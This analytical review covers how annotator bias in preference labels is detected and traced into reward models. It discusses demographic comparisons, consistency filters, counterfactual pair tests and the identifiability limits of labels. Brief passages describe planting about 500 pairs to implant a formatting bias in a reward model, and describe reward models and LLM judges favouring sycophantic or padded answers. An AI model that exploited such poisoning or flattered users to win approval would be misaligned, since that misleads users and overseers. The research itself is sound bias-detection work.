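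In *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics*, Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020) compared groups of annotators instead of individuals. Their data came from 4,053 crowdworkers who had marked personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, 2,190 of whom had given demographic details. For each characteristic, they selected comments that at least six people from each group had labelled, so both groups' labels covered the same texts. They then trained 20 classifiers per group, each time drawing six annotators at random for each comment.

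The table gives the average F1 on test labels from a mixture of both groups.

| Characteristic | First group | Second group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Men: 0.829 | Women: 0.838 | 0.83 |
| First language | English: 0.816 | Other: 0.764 | 0.001 |
| Age | Under 30: 0.863 | Over 30: 0.883 | Below 0.001 |
| Education | Up to high school: 0.873 | Beyond high school: 0.839 | Below 0.001 |

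Al Kuwatly and colleagues interpret a significant difference as evidence that the groups hold different norms, but their other results make this doubtful. If non-native speakers had their own norms, a classifier trained on their labels should predict those labels best. Yet it reached an F1 of 0.786 on them, while the classifier trained on native speakers' labels reached 0.818. For age and education, too, one group's labels produced the better classifier for both groups.

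The classifiers trained on labels from native speakers and from less educated annotators caught more attacks, possibly because those groups marked more comments as attacks and so gave their classifiers more examples to learn from. Because the groups in each comparison labelled the same comments, checking how often each group marked an attack would be a simpler and clearer test of bias.

Demographic groups may also be the wrong ones to compare. *Investigating Annotator Bias with a Graph-Based Approach* (Wich, Al Kuwatly and Groh, 2020) groups annotators using a graph of how similarly they label. This can find divisions that demographic questions would miss. It works only if annotators have labelled many of the same items, which is a problem for preference datasets with one label per pair. The graph also can't show which group's labels are closer to the standard they are meant to measure.

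### A personal coefficient for each annotator

If a preference dataset identifies its annotators, a regression can estimate each person's habits directly. Movva and colleagues did this for Community Alignment, using the features that their sparse autoencoder had found. They fitted a random-slopes model, in which each annotator has a personal coefficient:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + βₐ × z + γ × length difference)))

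Here z measures how much more of the feature response A has than response B, and βₐ is annotator a's coefficient. In the model, these coefficients follow a normal distribution with mean β and standard deviation τ. The mean β reflects habits that all annotators share, and τ measures how much annotators differ. If everyone penalised a feature equally, β would be negative and τ would be zero.

The researchers fitted the model in two stages. They first ran a separate regression for each annotator to estimate that person's coefficient and its standard error. These estimates vary more than the true coefficients do, because each one includes sampling error. The second stage removes this extra variation. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5 and a typical standard error of 0.3, the standard deviation of the true coefficients is about √(0.5² − 0.3²), or 0.4.

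The next table gives some of the results. The 18% is the researchers' own estimate, and the other percentages follow from the same normal distribution.

| Feature | Mean (β) | Spread (τ) | Annotators who lean the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs instead of lists | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Concrete suggestions without reframing the question | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Emphasises sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
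| Doesn't discuss food | 0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |

Annotators differed most over paragraphs and lists. If one response is a standard deviation more paragraph-like than an otherwise equal alternative, the average annotator picks it 41% of the time. This rises to 51% for an annotator whose coefficient is one τ above the mean and falls to 31% for one whose coefficient is one τ below. For food, 39% of annotators lean against the majority, but nearly all the coefficients are close to zero, so hardly any annotators have a strong preference. The spread of the coefficients is therefore a better measure of disagreement than the share of annotators who lean against the majority.

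Two standard ways of estimating the spread ranked the features similarly, as did estimates from two separate halves of the annotators. The 18% is less certain because it comes from a fitted curve, not a count of people. If annotators fell into two distinct groups, the true share could be quite different.

Part of the spread between annotators may also come from their prompts. Annotators started their own conversations, and someone who asks for travel itineraries may have more use for lists than someone who asks about a quarrel with a friend. Comparing annotators on the same prompts would help separate their preferences from the effects of topic.

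Movva and colleagues treat these differences as preferences that a model could be adapted to. They used up to 16 of each annotator's conversations to estimate a personal coefficient for paragraphs, which improved the AUC for predicting that person's other choices by up to 1.1%.

To use the model as a bias detector, a developer needs a standard to compare the coefficients against. If the instructions tell annotators to ignore formatting, the correct coefficient is zero, and the average annotator, at −0.37, is biased towards lists. A detector that flags outliers would wrongly flag an annotator at +0.05, who differs from the majority but follows the instructions almost perfectly.

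### Annotators who contradict themselves

Comparing annotators with their own earlier judgements avoids treating the majority as correct. Ghafouri and colleagues did this with PRISM, where people had scored chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, where 100 people had rated how harmful prompts were. The researchers used embeddings to find pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

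Both figures probably overstate how often people contradict themselves. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 71 didn't have identical prompts and responses, and different responses can deserve different scores. Only 44 pairs matched in prompt, response and model. In PluriHarms, the comparisons came from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that in four of these pairs, one prompt was more harmful than the other.

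The remaining three pairs provide better evidence, because only the wording differed. People's two ratings for these pairs were more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

To study the effect on the whole dataset, the researchers used a different measure, the inconsistency ratio:

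inconsistency ratio = variance of an annotator's ratings within one theme / variance expected in a random set of that annotator's ratings

The themes are kinds of harm, such as privacy or self-harm. A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The researchers kept the half of annotators with the lower ratios and repeatedly drew panels of five from them. A prompt counted as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. The majority label differed from that of panels drawn from all annotators for 18.6% of prompts.

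The 18.6% figure is hard to verify because the paper's appendix doesn't state the total number of prompts. It reports that the majority label changes on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of the annotators votes, and on 11 when only the less consistent half does. If 17 prompts are 18.6% of the total, the total would be about 91. The paper also doesn't report how many labels change when the annotators are split in half at random. Even a random split could change the majority on prompts where opinion is almost evenly divided.

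### Error or viewpoint

More consistent annotators tend to rate prompts as more harmful, so this filter makes the labels stricter. It may remove errors or a more permissive viewpoint, depending on what the ratio measures.

Consider a theme with five prompts about violence, three that ask for instructions and two that ask for fiction.

| Annotator's rule | Ratings for instructions | Ratings for fiction | Variance |
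|---|---|---|---|
| All violence is harmful | 90, 90, 90 | 90, 90 | 0 |
| Only instructions are harmful | 90, 90, 90 | 20, 20 | 1,176 |

If a random set of each annotator's ratings has a variance of 1,000, the first annotator's ratio is 0 and the second's is about 1.2. The second annotator therefore looks less consistent than chance, despite applying a clear rule without exception. They are also more permissive on average. Removing annotators like this would remove a viewpoint from the data.

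Carelessness could produce the same pattern. Someone who picks ratings at random averages about 50, which lowers the mean on prompts that careful annotators rate at 80. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations using harmless prompts, which careless annotators would rate higher than other people do, while permissive ones would rate them as low or lower. PluriHarms includes very mild prompts, with average ratings of about 6, so researchers could check this with existing data.

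Age, gender, politics and the other recorded traits hardly predicted the ratio. This suggests the filter doesn't mainly remove one demographic group. However, people of the same age and politics can still disagree about what is harmful.

After accounting for those traits, differences between annotators explained only about 11% of the remaining variance in the ratio, while differences between themes explained about half. How consistent someone appears therefore depends more on the theme than on the person, and removing whole annotators discards many labels that may be sound. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering would improve a reward model. Until someone does, a developer would do better to filter on contradictory answers to identical items, which are much harder to explain as a viewpoint.

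### A shift that annotators share

Comparing annotators with one another can't reveal a bias that affects all of them, and comparing each annotator's own judgments may not either. In their rater-state hypothesis, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that long exposure to stressful or distressing material makes annotators prefer responses that validate a user's feelings immediately and delay practical advice. Annotators who work for the same vendor, on the same material and under the same conditions, might develop this preference together.

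Suppose 20% of labels come from people in this state, and being in it raises their chance of choosing the validating response by 15 percentage points. The overall chance rises by 0.20 × 15, or 3 points, so an even split becomes 53 to 47.

Shared conditions also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and their judgements correlate at 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much independent information as 48 unrelated annotators. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real values for preference labelling.

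An agreement check compares several people's labels for the same pair to find annotators who disagree with the rest. A shift shared by all the annotators can improve the results of this check by raising agreement. If each annotator independently chooses the validating response 60% of the time, two annotators agree on 52% of pairs (0.6² + 0.4²). If stress raises that rate to 75% for everyone, they agree on 62.5%. As with a shared length bias, testing a reward model on new labels from the same people won't reveal the shift either.

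Repeating an item within one session would probably miss it too, since the annotator would be in a similar state both times. Repeating items at the start and end of a working day, or before and after several weeks of distressing content, would be more likely to detect it.

Five predictions follow from the hypothesis. The first is that annotators' preference for validating responses increases with their exposure to distressing content, but testing this requires records that only companies hold. The other four are about how tuned models behave. For example, an affected model should be unusually validating when a user is in distress but not when answering a factual question. But a company could also train that behaviour deliberately, so finding it wouldn't show that stressed annotators caused it.

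The 30 September 2026 version of the paper has no results. Its planned pilot will compare three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an open language model, to test whether the proposed measures of validating language are reliable. GPT-4o provided preference ratings for that model's training, so the pilot can't show how stress affects human annotators, and the paper doesn't claim it will.

Evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation, with little from preference labelling. An experiment could randomly assign annotators to label either distressing or neutral material first, then give both groups the same preference pairs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that studies that induce stress would need ethical review because they could retraumatise participants.

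### The data these checks need

Each check needs information that preference datasets often omit.

| Question | Data needed | Public datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Do individuals weigh a feature differently? | Annotator identifiers and many labels per person | Community Alignment |
| Do people contradict themselves? | Identifiers and repeated or reworded items | PRISM, PluriHarms |
| Do demographic groups differ? | Identifiers and demographics | Community Alignment, PRISM, PluriHarms |
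| Does judgement drift with exposure? | Identifiers, timestamps and a history of what each person has labelled | None identified |

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that timestamps are often available, but records of breaks, workload and earlier content usually aren't. *When do annotator demographics matter?* introduces POPQUORN, a text-labelling dataset with 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people chosen to match the US population by sex, age and race. However, the annotations aren't choices between chatbot responses.

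Repeated items are the easiest of these to add. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Twenty repeats give only a rough estimate of an annotator's consistency, with a margin of error of nearly 18 percentage points either way for someone who makes the same choice 80% of the time. They are usually enough to notice a person who answers at random, but not to rank careful annotators.

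## Testing a reward model to find what its labels taught it

Checks on individual annotators need records that most public datasets lack. A developer can instead look for bias indirectly, by testing a reward model trained on the labels. The test uses counterfactual pairs, such as a short and a padded version of the same answer. If the reward model consistently scores the longer version higher, the developer can then check the labels for a preference for length.

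In a reward model test, the developer deliberately changes one feature, whereas a regression on the labels has difficulty separating features that usually occur together. The test also works on a published reward model whose labels are private. Its weakness is that a preference in the reward model may not have come from the labels.

### Writing the pairs

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of this kind. It tested four public reward models for five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

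Asking a language model to add jargon to an answer usually changes other things too, such as the rhythm of the sentences. To reduce this problem, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each answer to add the feature being tested, then rewrite the result to remove it. The test compares the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, so side effects of rewriting should appear in both.

Each feature had 100 pairs. The prompts for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the researchers generated prompts that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used questions about language-processing research, where a vague answer is clearly worse.

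The double rewrite still leaves some differences besides the one being tested. In the paper's example of vagueness, the vague answer is divided into labelled points, while the specific one is ordinary prose. A reward model that scores the vague answer higher may be responding to its structure. In the example of length, the longer answer also adds a recommended amount of exercise and a mention of cortisol. The paper prints the same prompt for removing structure as for removing sycophancy. This may be a copying error, but if the researchers used that prompt, the two versions in the structure pairs may have differed less than intended.

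### Comparing the reward models with people

Three people judged each pair, and their majority vote counted as the human preference. For four features, the judges were paid workers in the United States and United Kingdom, who could also mark a pair as a tie. The vagueness pairs needed expert knowledge, so three of the researchers judged those.

Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The rate was 12.6% for structure, but for jargon and vagueness it was above the 50% expected from random guessing.

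Part of the 39.4% comes from people disagreeing with each other. The paper's agreement rates imply that, where there was a majority, all three people chose the same response in about 57% of the vagueness pairs, but only 22% of the sycophancy pairs and 16% of the length pairs. Three people choosing at random would all agree 25% of the time, or less often if some votes were ties. For length and sycophancy, the majority is therefore a poor guide to what people in general prefer, and even an unbiased reward model would often contradict it.

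Comparing how often people and reward models favoured each feature gives a clearer picture.

| Feature added | People preferred it | Reward models scored it higher | Labels in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | About 90% | 89.5% | Favoured it 65.5% of the time |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | Favoured it 54.4% of the time |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | Correlation similar to people's choices in the test |
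| Vagueness | Much less often than the models | About 61% | Correlation similar to people's choices in the test |
| Sycophancy | About 50% | Slightly less often than people | Correlation similar to people's choices in the test |

The reward models favoured length and jargon more than people did, by about 26 points each. They did not favour sycophancy more than people did, but three commercial chat models tested as judges did, choosing the more agreeable answer about 75 to 85% of the time. A developer who replaces human annotators with a language model could therefore add sycophancy to the labels.

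### Looking for the same preferences in the labels

All four reward models were trained on Skywork, a collection of public preference datasets. The researchers examined 2,500 of its pairs, and the table's last column summarises the results. The percentages for structure and jargon cover only pairs where one response had the feature and the other didn't.

The results for structure fit the idea that reward models learn their preferences from the labels. The evidence for jargon is weaker, because a 54.4% share could be chance if fewer than about 500 of the 2,500 pairs differed in jargon. The results for length fit poorly. People in the test usually chose the shorter version, and the training labels showed a similar correlation, so those labels don't obviously explain why the reward models favoured longer answers.

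Skywork also contains many labels from language models, although Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the labels as human. So even if a reward model clearly matched this dataset, that would not show that human annotators had the preference.

The researchers conclude that training can magnify slight preferences in the data. The percentages can't establish this, because any lead in score, however small, is counted as a preference. If annotators choose the structured response 65.5% of the time when two answers are otherwise equal, the corresponding lead in the Bradley-Terry formula is 0.64. A reward model that learnt exactly this lead would score the structured version higher in 100% of otherwise identical pairs, without magnifying the preference. To test for magnification, researchers should compare the lead in score with the log-odds in the labels.

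### Biases in newer reward models

Well-known biases persist in recent reward models, although sometimes in the opposite direction. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four at or near the top of a public ranking and one older model based on DeBERTa.

The test for length bias used school maths questions, where a longer answer can be just as correct as a short one. Each question had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer. The unpadded answers averaged under 200 words and the padded ones averaged 477. An unbiased reward model would choose the correct answer over the wrong one just as often when the correct answer was padded as when it wasn't.

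None of the five models passed this test. The DeBERTa model chose correct answers more often when they were padded. Several newer models chose correct answers less often when they were padded, so padding sometimes made a correct answer lose to a wrong one. The researchers link this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length. A reward model may therefore penalise long answers because its developers corrected for length earlier, rather than because annotators disliked long answers.

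The reward models also penalised uncertainty. When a correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it lacked the hedge. Sycophancy persisted too, and the models' scores were also biased by the order of the answers and by how closely a response resembled the writing of particular language models.

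### Race and gender cues

A reward model can also respond to irrelevant details. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) added sentences such as "I am a woman." or "I am black." to the start of responses without changing the user's prompt. These openings are unnatural in a chatbot's answer, and the researchers intended them only as a diagnostic.

The first of their two tests compares a reward model's scores for the same response with different openings. One model, built on Llama 2 7B, was trained on Reddit comments about legal problems, with users' upvotes as labels. It scored a comment higher with the opening "I am a woman." than with no opening 98.8% of the time, and higher than with "I am a man." 90% of the time. It scored "I am black." above "I am white." 79% of the time.

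These figures could still reflect tiny differences in score. The second test shows more about how strongly the openings affect the score, because it adds them to two different comments, one of which is preferred in the labels. Without any opening, the reward model scored the preferred comment higher 79% of the time. Adding "I am a woman." to the other comment cut this to about 61%, so the opening often outweighed whatever else the model had learnt about the comments.

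To find the source of the biases, Kumar and colleagues trained reward models from seven different language models. They also asked the original language models which response was better. Before training on preferences, the language models disagreed. For example, Flan-T5-Large favoured "white" over "hispanic", while Falcon-7B did the opposite. After training on the Reddit data, nearly all the reward models favoured the same openings. The researchers conclude that the biases come mainly from the dataset.

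That is good evidence for a shared cause in training, but it doesn't show that Reddit users favour women, because the researchers did not check whether comments by women got more upvotes. On the Reddit datasets, even comments that opened with "I am a man." scored higher than those with no added opening, so the reward models may partly have learnt to favour comments that begin with something personal. Adding a neutral sentence such as "I am at home." would have tested this.

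The direction also depends on the dataset. Reward models trained on HH-RLHF, whose responses are machine-written, favoured no opening over either gender cue and tended to favour "white" over "black".

### Explanations that pass a two-way test

These tests cover only the features that researchers think to try. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to propose features. The explainer reads two responses to the same prompt and suggests why a particular reward model scored one higher, for example because it "uses concise, direct wording". Another language model then adds that feature to the lower-scored response and removes it from the higher-scored one. An explanation passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it.

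The researchers trained the explainer further, using both explanations that passed and ones that failed. On new pairs, 38 to 48% of its explanations then passed in both directions, compared with 35 to 38% for GPT-4o without this training. If an edit with no real effect moves the score up or down at random, about a quarter of worthless explanations would pass by chance. A developer should therefore test an important explanation with several rewrites and on many pairs.

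An edit can also change more than the behaviour it targets. In one example, a user asked why cattle can fly, and the lower-scored response contradicted itself about whether they have wings. To make the response more direct, the editing model added "No—cattle cannot fly." The score rose from 0.3 to 3.0, but the edit also made the answer clearer about the facts.

From 50 pairs scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, the researchers identified six possible biases:

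- padding
- polished or formal wording
- repeating the user's details back to them
- adding topics beyond the request
- assertive wording
- precise-looking statements of uncertainty

Before this search, the explainer had already been trained on the counterfactual pairs from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, which include examples of padding and sycophancy. The researchers also used GPT-5.5 to help decide which explanations described biases and which described real quality. Fifty pairs are enough to suggest biases worth testing, but too few to show how common they are.

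Training the reward model against the six biases raised its score on a test of resistance to superficial features from 70.2 to 78.7. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so most of the improvement didn't depend on knowing the biases. He et al. did not trace the six biases back to the labels that RM-Mistral-7B was trained on.

### How few labels it takes

A small group of labels can create a strong bias in a reward model, and such a small group is easy to miss. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) took UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, and removed every pair that contained the format they were studying, which left 71,600 pairs. They then added a few pairs in which the two responses differed only in that format and the label favoured the formatted one. The table shows how often the resulting reward models scored the formatted version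 higher in 200 test pairs.

| Planted pairs, as a share of the original data | Bold type | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

At 0.70%, only about 500 pairs are planted. A random sample of 2,500, the number Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, would contain about 17 of them. The planted pairs would also barely change averages over the whole dataset.

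The result is less alarming than "under 1%" suggests, because the planted pairs were the only ones left that contained the format. They made up 0.7% of the dataset but all of its direct evidence about bold type or lists. Suppose a dataset already had 20,000 pairs in which only one response used a list, and annotators had preferred the list in half of them. Adding 500 pairs that favour lists would raise that share to only 51.2%, and the effect on the reward model would probably be much smaller. A developer tracing a bias should therefore start with the pairs that differ in the feature, however few there are, and check whether a small group of them accounts for the bias.

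Zhang and colleagues also compared two public models with their training data. The first, FsfairX, is a reward model trained on a mixture of preference datasets. The second, Zephyr, is a language model tuned by DPO on a version of UltraFeedback. Zephyr's reward for a response is how much tuning raised the response's probability. In the next table, "more common in" shows whether the pattern appeared more often in preferred or rejected responses. The percentages show how often each model favoured a response with the pattern over the same response without it.

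| Pattern | FsfairX data: more common in | FsfairX favours it | Zephyr data: more common in | Zephyr favours it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | Preferred | 95.5% | Preferred | 37.5% |
| Lists | Preferred | 68.5% | Preferred | 50% |
| Emojis | Rejected | 15% | Preferred | 26.5% |
| Exclamation marks | Rejected | 28.5% | Rejected | 72% |
| Links | Preferred | 64.5% | Preferred | 58% |
| Affirmative tone | Preferred | 59.5% | Rejected | 21% |

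All six of FsfairX's preferences match the direction in the data, even though some of the differences are very small. Emojis, for instance, appeared in 0.49% of preferred responses and 0.61% of rejected ones. The researchers say that Zephyr's preferences are also consistent with its data, but only those for links and affirmative tone match. Exclamation marks were slightly less common in preferred responses, yet Zephyr favoured them 72% of the time. A developer who inferred the labels' biases from Zephyr's scores would get three of the six patterns backwards.

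### When the labels are not the source

The main objection to this indirect route is that a reward model starts out as a language model, with tendencies it acquired before it was trained on any preference labels. The first row of Zhang and colleagues' results is weak evidence for this. After they removed every pair with bold type, the reward model still scored the bold version higher in 57.5% of 200 test pairs, which is only slightly more than chance would explain.

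Stronger evidence comes from Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They gave reward models prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every entry in the model's vocabulary as a possible answer. Reward models built on Google's Gemma tended to rank words about relationships higher, such as "love" and "friends", while those built on Meta's Llama tended to favor words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "capability". An earlier comparison used a Gemma and a Llama reward model that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. Their top answers were variations of "Love" and "Freedom" respectively. The original Gemma and Llama language models differed in the same way.

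The researchers then trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama, with identical data and settings. On Skywork's 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early in training but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. With another dataset, the gap shrank substantially only after roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on Qwen, a third model family, still differed from the others after training on 100,000 pairs.

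One-word answers are very different from ordinary chatbot responses, where these differences may be larger or smaller. Still, the reward models learned different preferences from the same labels, so the labels can't be the whole explanation. Bharadwaj and colleagues also used Gemma and Llama reward models trained on Skywork, but their main results average over all four models. Separate results for each would have shown whether the preference for length depended on the original language model.

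These results seem to conflict with those of Kumar and colleagues, whose reward models became more alike after training. One possible explanation, which neither study tested, is that training replaces a model's original tendency only where the labels bear on it. The Reddit data may have contained strong evidence about personal openings, while Skywork may contain little about whether love is better than freedom.

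A reward model's bias can also come from the responses being compared. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found in *Alignment Tampering* that if the better responses tend to have an unrelated feature, a reward model can learn to favour that feature from labels given purely for quality.

### Control runs that would identify the source

A developer can separate these explanations by training several reward models and changing one thing at a time.

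| Control run | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Keep the data and start from a different language model | If the bias changes, the original language model contributes to it |
| Keep the language model and responses, but swap the labels in a random half of the pairs | If the bias remains, it doesn't depend on what the annotators preferred |
| Reverse the labels only where the two responses differ in the feature | If the bias reverses, the reward model learnt it from those labels |
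| Have the same annotators label counterfactual pairs, and train on those | If the bias disappears, the annotators probably favoured something that usually accompanied the feature |

The second run is especially useful for length, since *Aligning to Illusions* showed that a reward model can favour long responses even after random swapping. It also avoids the problem that a language model has no layer for outputting a score until reward model training begins. Kumar and colleagues had to question the original language models in words instead, which is a different measurement from a reward score.

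The third run shows that a bias came through the labels, but not why annotators chose the labels they did. They may have liked lists, or chosen better answers that happened to contain lists. Only the fourth run distinguishes between these explanations, and it must use the original annotators because a new group may have different preferences.

Each run should be repeated with several random seeds, since two reward models trained on the same data can differ by chance. The developer should also measure by how much one version outscores the other, as well as how often. None of the studies described here included all four runs. Christian and colleagues did the first run, as did Kumar and colleagues, but neither group reports a run with random or reversed labels.

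If the runs suggest that the labels are responsible, the developer has to find which ones. Influence functions could help if the developer uses counterfactual pairs as the trusted set and marks the version without the unwanted feature as preferred. This might not work well with pairs that a language model has rewritten. Min and colleagues' detector became much less accurate when the trusted pairs came from a different dataset, and rewritten responses could differ from the training data just as much.

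## Limits on detecting subtle and unknown bias

Researchers can use control runs to show that a reward model learnt a preference from its labels, but they can't tell from the labels alone whether that preference is a bias. Detecting a slight bias can also take more preference pairs than a large public dataset contains.

### Why labels can't separate quality from bias

The log-odds that A beats B are q(A) − q(B) + b × (f(A) − f(B)), where q is quality, f is a feature such as length, and b is the strength of the bias. If there were no bias and the quality of each response were instead q + b × f, the log-odds would be the same, so any set of labels, however large, would be equally probable in both cases.

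Many other scenarios also fit the data. The table uses the earlier example, in which annotators choose a 300-word response over a 100-word one about 60% of the time.

| What is true | Quality lead of the longer response | Bias per hundred words | Log-odds for the longer response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The responses are equally good, and annotators favour length | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| The longer response is better, and there is no bias | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
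| The shorter response is better, and annotators strongly favour length | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The longer response is much better, and annotators dislike length | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

A regression can produce a single value for b only because the researcher has replaced q with something measurable and assumed that any remaining difference in quality is unrelated to length. The margin of error accounts for random variation but not for the possibility that this assumption is wrong.

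### Inferring what irrational people want

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a more general version of this result for inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what people want from what they do. The paper models a person as a reward function, which describes what they want, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all their biases. For preference labels, the reward function corresponds to quality and the planner to the way an annotator chooses.

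Their first theorem is that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because some possible planner would produce that behaviour whatever the person wants.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward function together. They showed that, in any reasonable programming language, three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

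- The person wants nothing and would act the same way regardless.
- The person wants exactly what they do and is perfectly rational.
- The person wants the opposite of what they do and always chooses the worst option.

Reversing both the goals and the planner in any sensible explanation gives another explanation that is about equally simple. The researchers also argue that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, but leave this as a conjecture.

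People regularly recognise one another's mistakes and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that to do this, people must share "normative assumptions" that they didn't learn from observing behaviour alone. For preference labels, a stated standard such as "no credit for words that add nothing" serves as a normative assumption.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can separate "better" from "more agreeable". More preference data alone won't solve sycophancy, but that doesn't mean the problem can't be fixed. For example, a developer who knows that a user's claim is false also knows that a response endorsing it is wrong.

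### Learning the bias along with the goal

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether modest assumptions are enough in practice. They simulated people moving around a grid in search of rewards. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or tempted by nearby rewards. Each type came in two versions, one of which also made random errors.

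The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the planner, then used it to infer the rewards. All versions of the method assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. One version also had the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 tasks. Another had no true rewards but began with a network trained to imitate perfect planning. The table shows how much of the maximum reward someone could collect by acting on the inferred rewards, averaged over the relevant simulated people.

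| Method | Without random errors | With random errors | All 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model of perfect planning | 96% | 48% | 72% |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learned planner, starting from perfect planning | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Learned planner with neither | 3% | 3% | 3% |

The last row shows the theorem's practical effect. Without known rewards or a starting assumption that people are roughly rational, the method learned almost nothing useful.

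Shah and colleagues conclude that the harm from using an approximate neural planner outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. Their results support this for people who make no random errors, but the learned planners did much better when people made such errors. An exact model that allowed for random errors would have been a fairer comparison. The tests are also far simpler than labelling chatbot responses.

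*Human irrationality* (2021) argues that biases can sometimes make goals easier to infer. In one example, a rational person stays away from a hole whatever reward they prefer, while an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. The optimist's behaviour therefore reveals more about what they want, but only to an observer who knows they are optimistic.

### Information that breaks the tie

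Trusted labels provide a separate measurement of quality, but comparing other labels with them shows only how much more biased one group of annotators is than the other. If unbiased experts split evenly on pairs where other annotators choose the longer response 60% of the time, the other annotators have a bias of 0.2 per hundred words. If the experts have a bias of 0.1, they choose the longer response about 55% of the time on the same pairs, and the comparison gives only 0.1 for the other annotators.

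On tasks with checkable answers, such as arithmetic, developers can see whether annotators choose a long wrong answer over a short correct one. Applying the result to other tasks assumes that annotators have the same biases there, but Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different tasks. For example, an annotator might ignore length when they can check a sum but rely on it when judging medical advice.

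Randomising the order of the responses gives the cleanest test, because a response's position can't affect its quality. If the left response wins 53% of the time, annotators have a bias of 0.12 in log-odds towards that position. The developer needs a record of the order but doesn't have to judge any response.

Randomising style gives less conclusive evidence of bias. A developer could show some annotators an answer with bullet points and others the same answer without them. This measures how much bullet points influence choices, if the edit changes nothing else. It doesn't show that the influence is a bias, because readers may find a list easier to follow.

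Averaging repeated ratings reduces random errors if the errors are independent, but it can't separate quality from bias, because both persist across repeats. Repeats are more informative if something irrelevant to quality, such as the order of the responses, changes between them.

### Hiding part of the input

These methods work best when someone already suspects a particular bias. Researchers studying natural language inference, the task in MNLI, developed two ways to look for biases nobody had named.

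The first method is to hide information that the task requires and see whether a model can still predict the labels. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) used it on MNLI and an earlier dataset, SNLI, in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. To build these datasets, crowdworkers read a sentence (the premise) and wrote three others (hypotheses): one that had to be true given the premise, one that might be true and one that couldn't be.

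The researchers trained a simple text classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. It was right 67.0% of the time on SNLI, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MNLI's two test sets, it was right about 53% of the time, compared with 35%. Nobody can tell whether a sentence follows from a premise without seeing the premise, so most of this accuracy must come from patterns in how the workers wrote the hypotheses.

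The patterns were visible in the words associated with each label. Workers often used "nobody" or "never" to write a contradiction, and general words such as "outdoors" to write a statement that had to be true. Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, whose worked example included "animals" and "outdoors".

*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that language models, like human writers, produce these patterns when they write datasets. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that individual words and negation are enough to predict, with over 78% accuracy, which hypotheses make such a classifier confident.

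A pattern like this doesn't mean any particular label is wrong. Gururangan and colleagues also warn that deleting the examples their classifier got right could create new patterns. If a developer deleted every contradiction containing "no", the word would become a sign that the hypothesis was not a contradiction.

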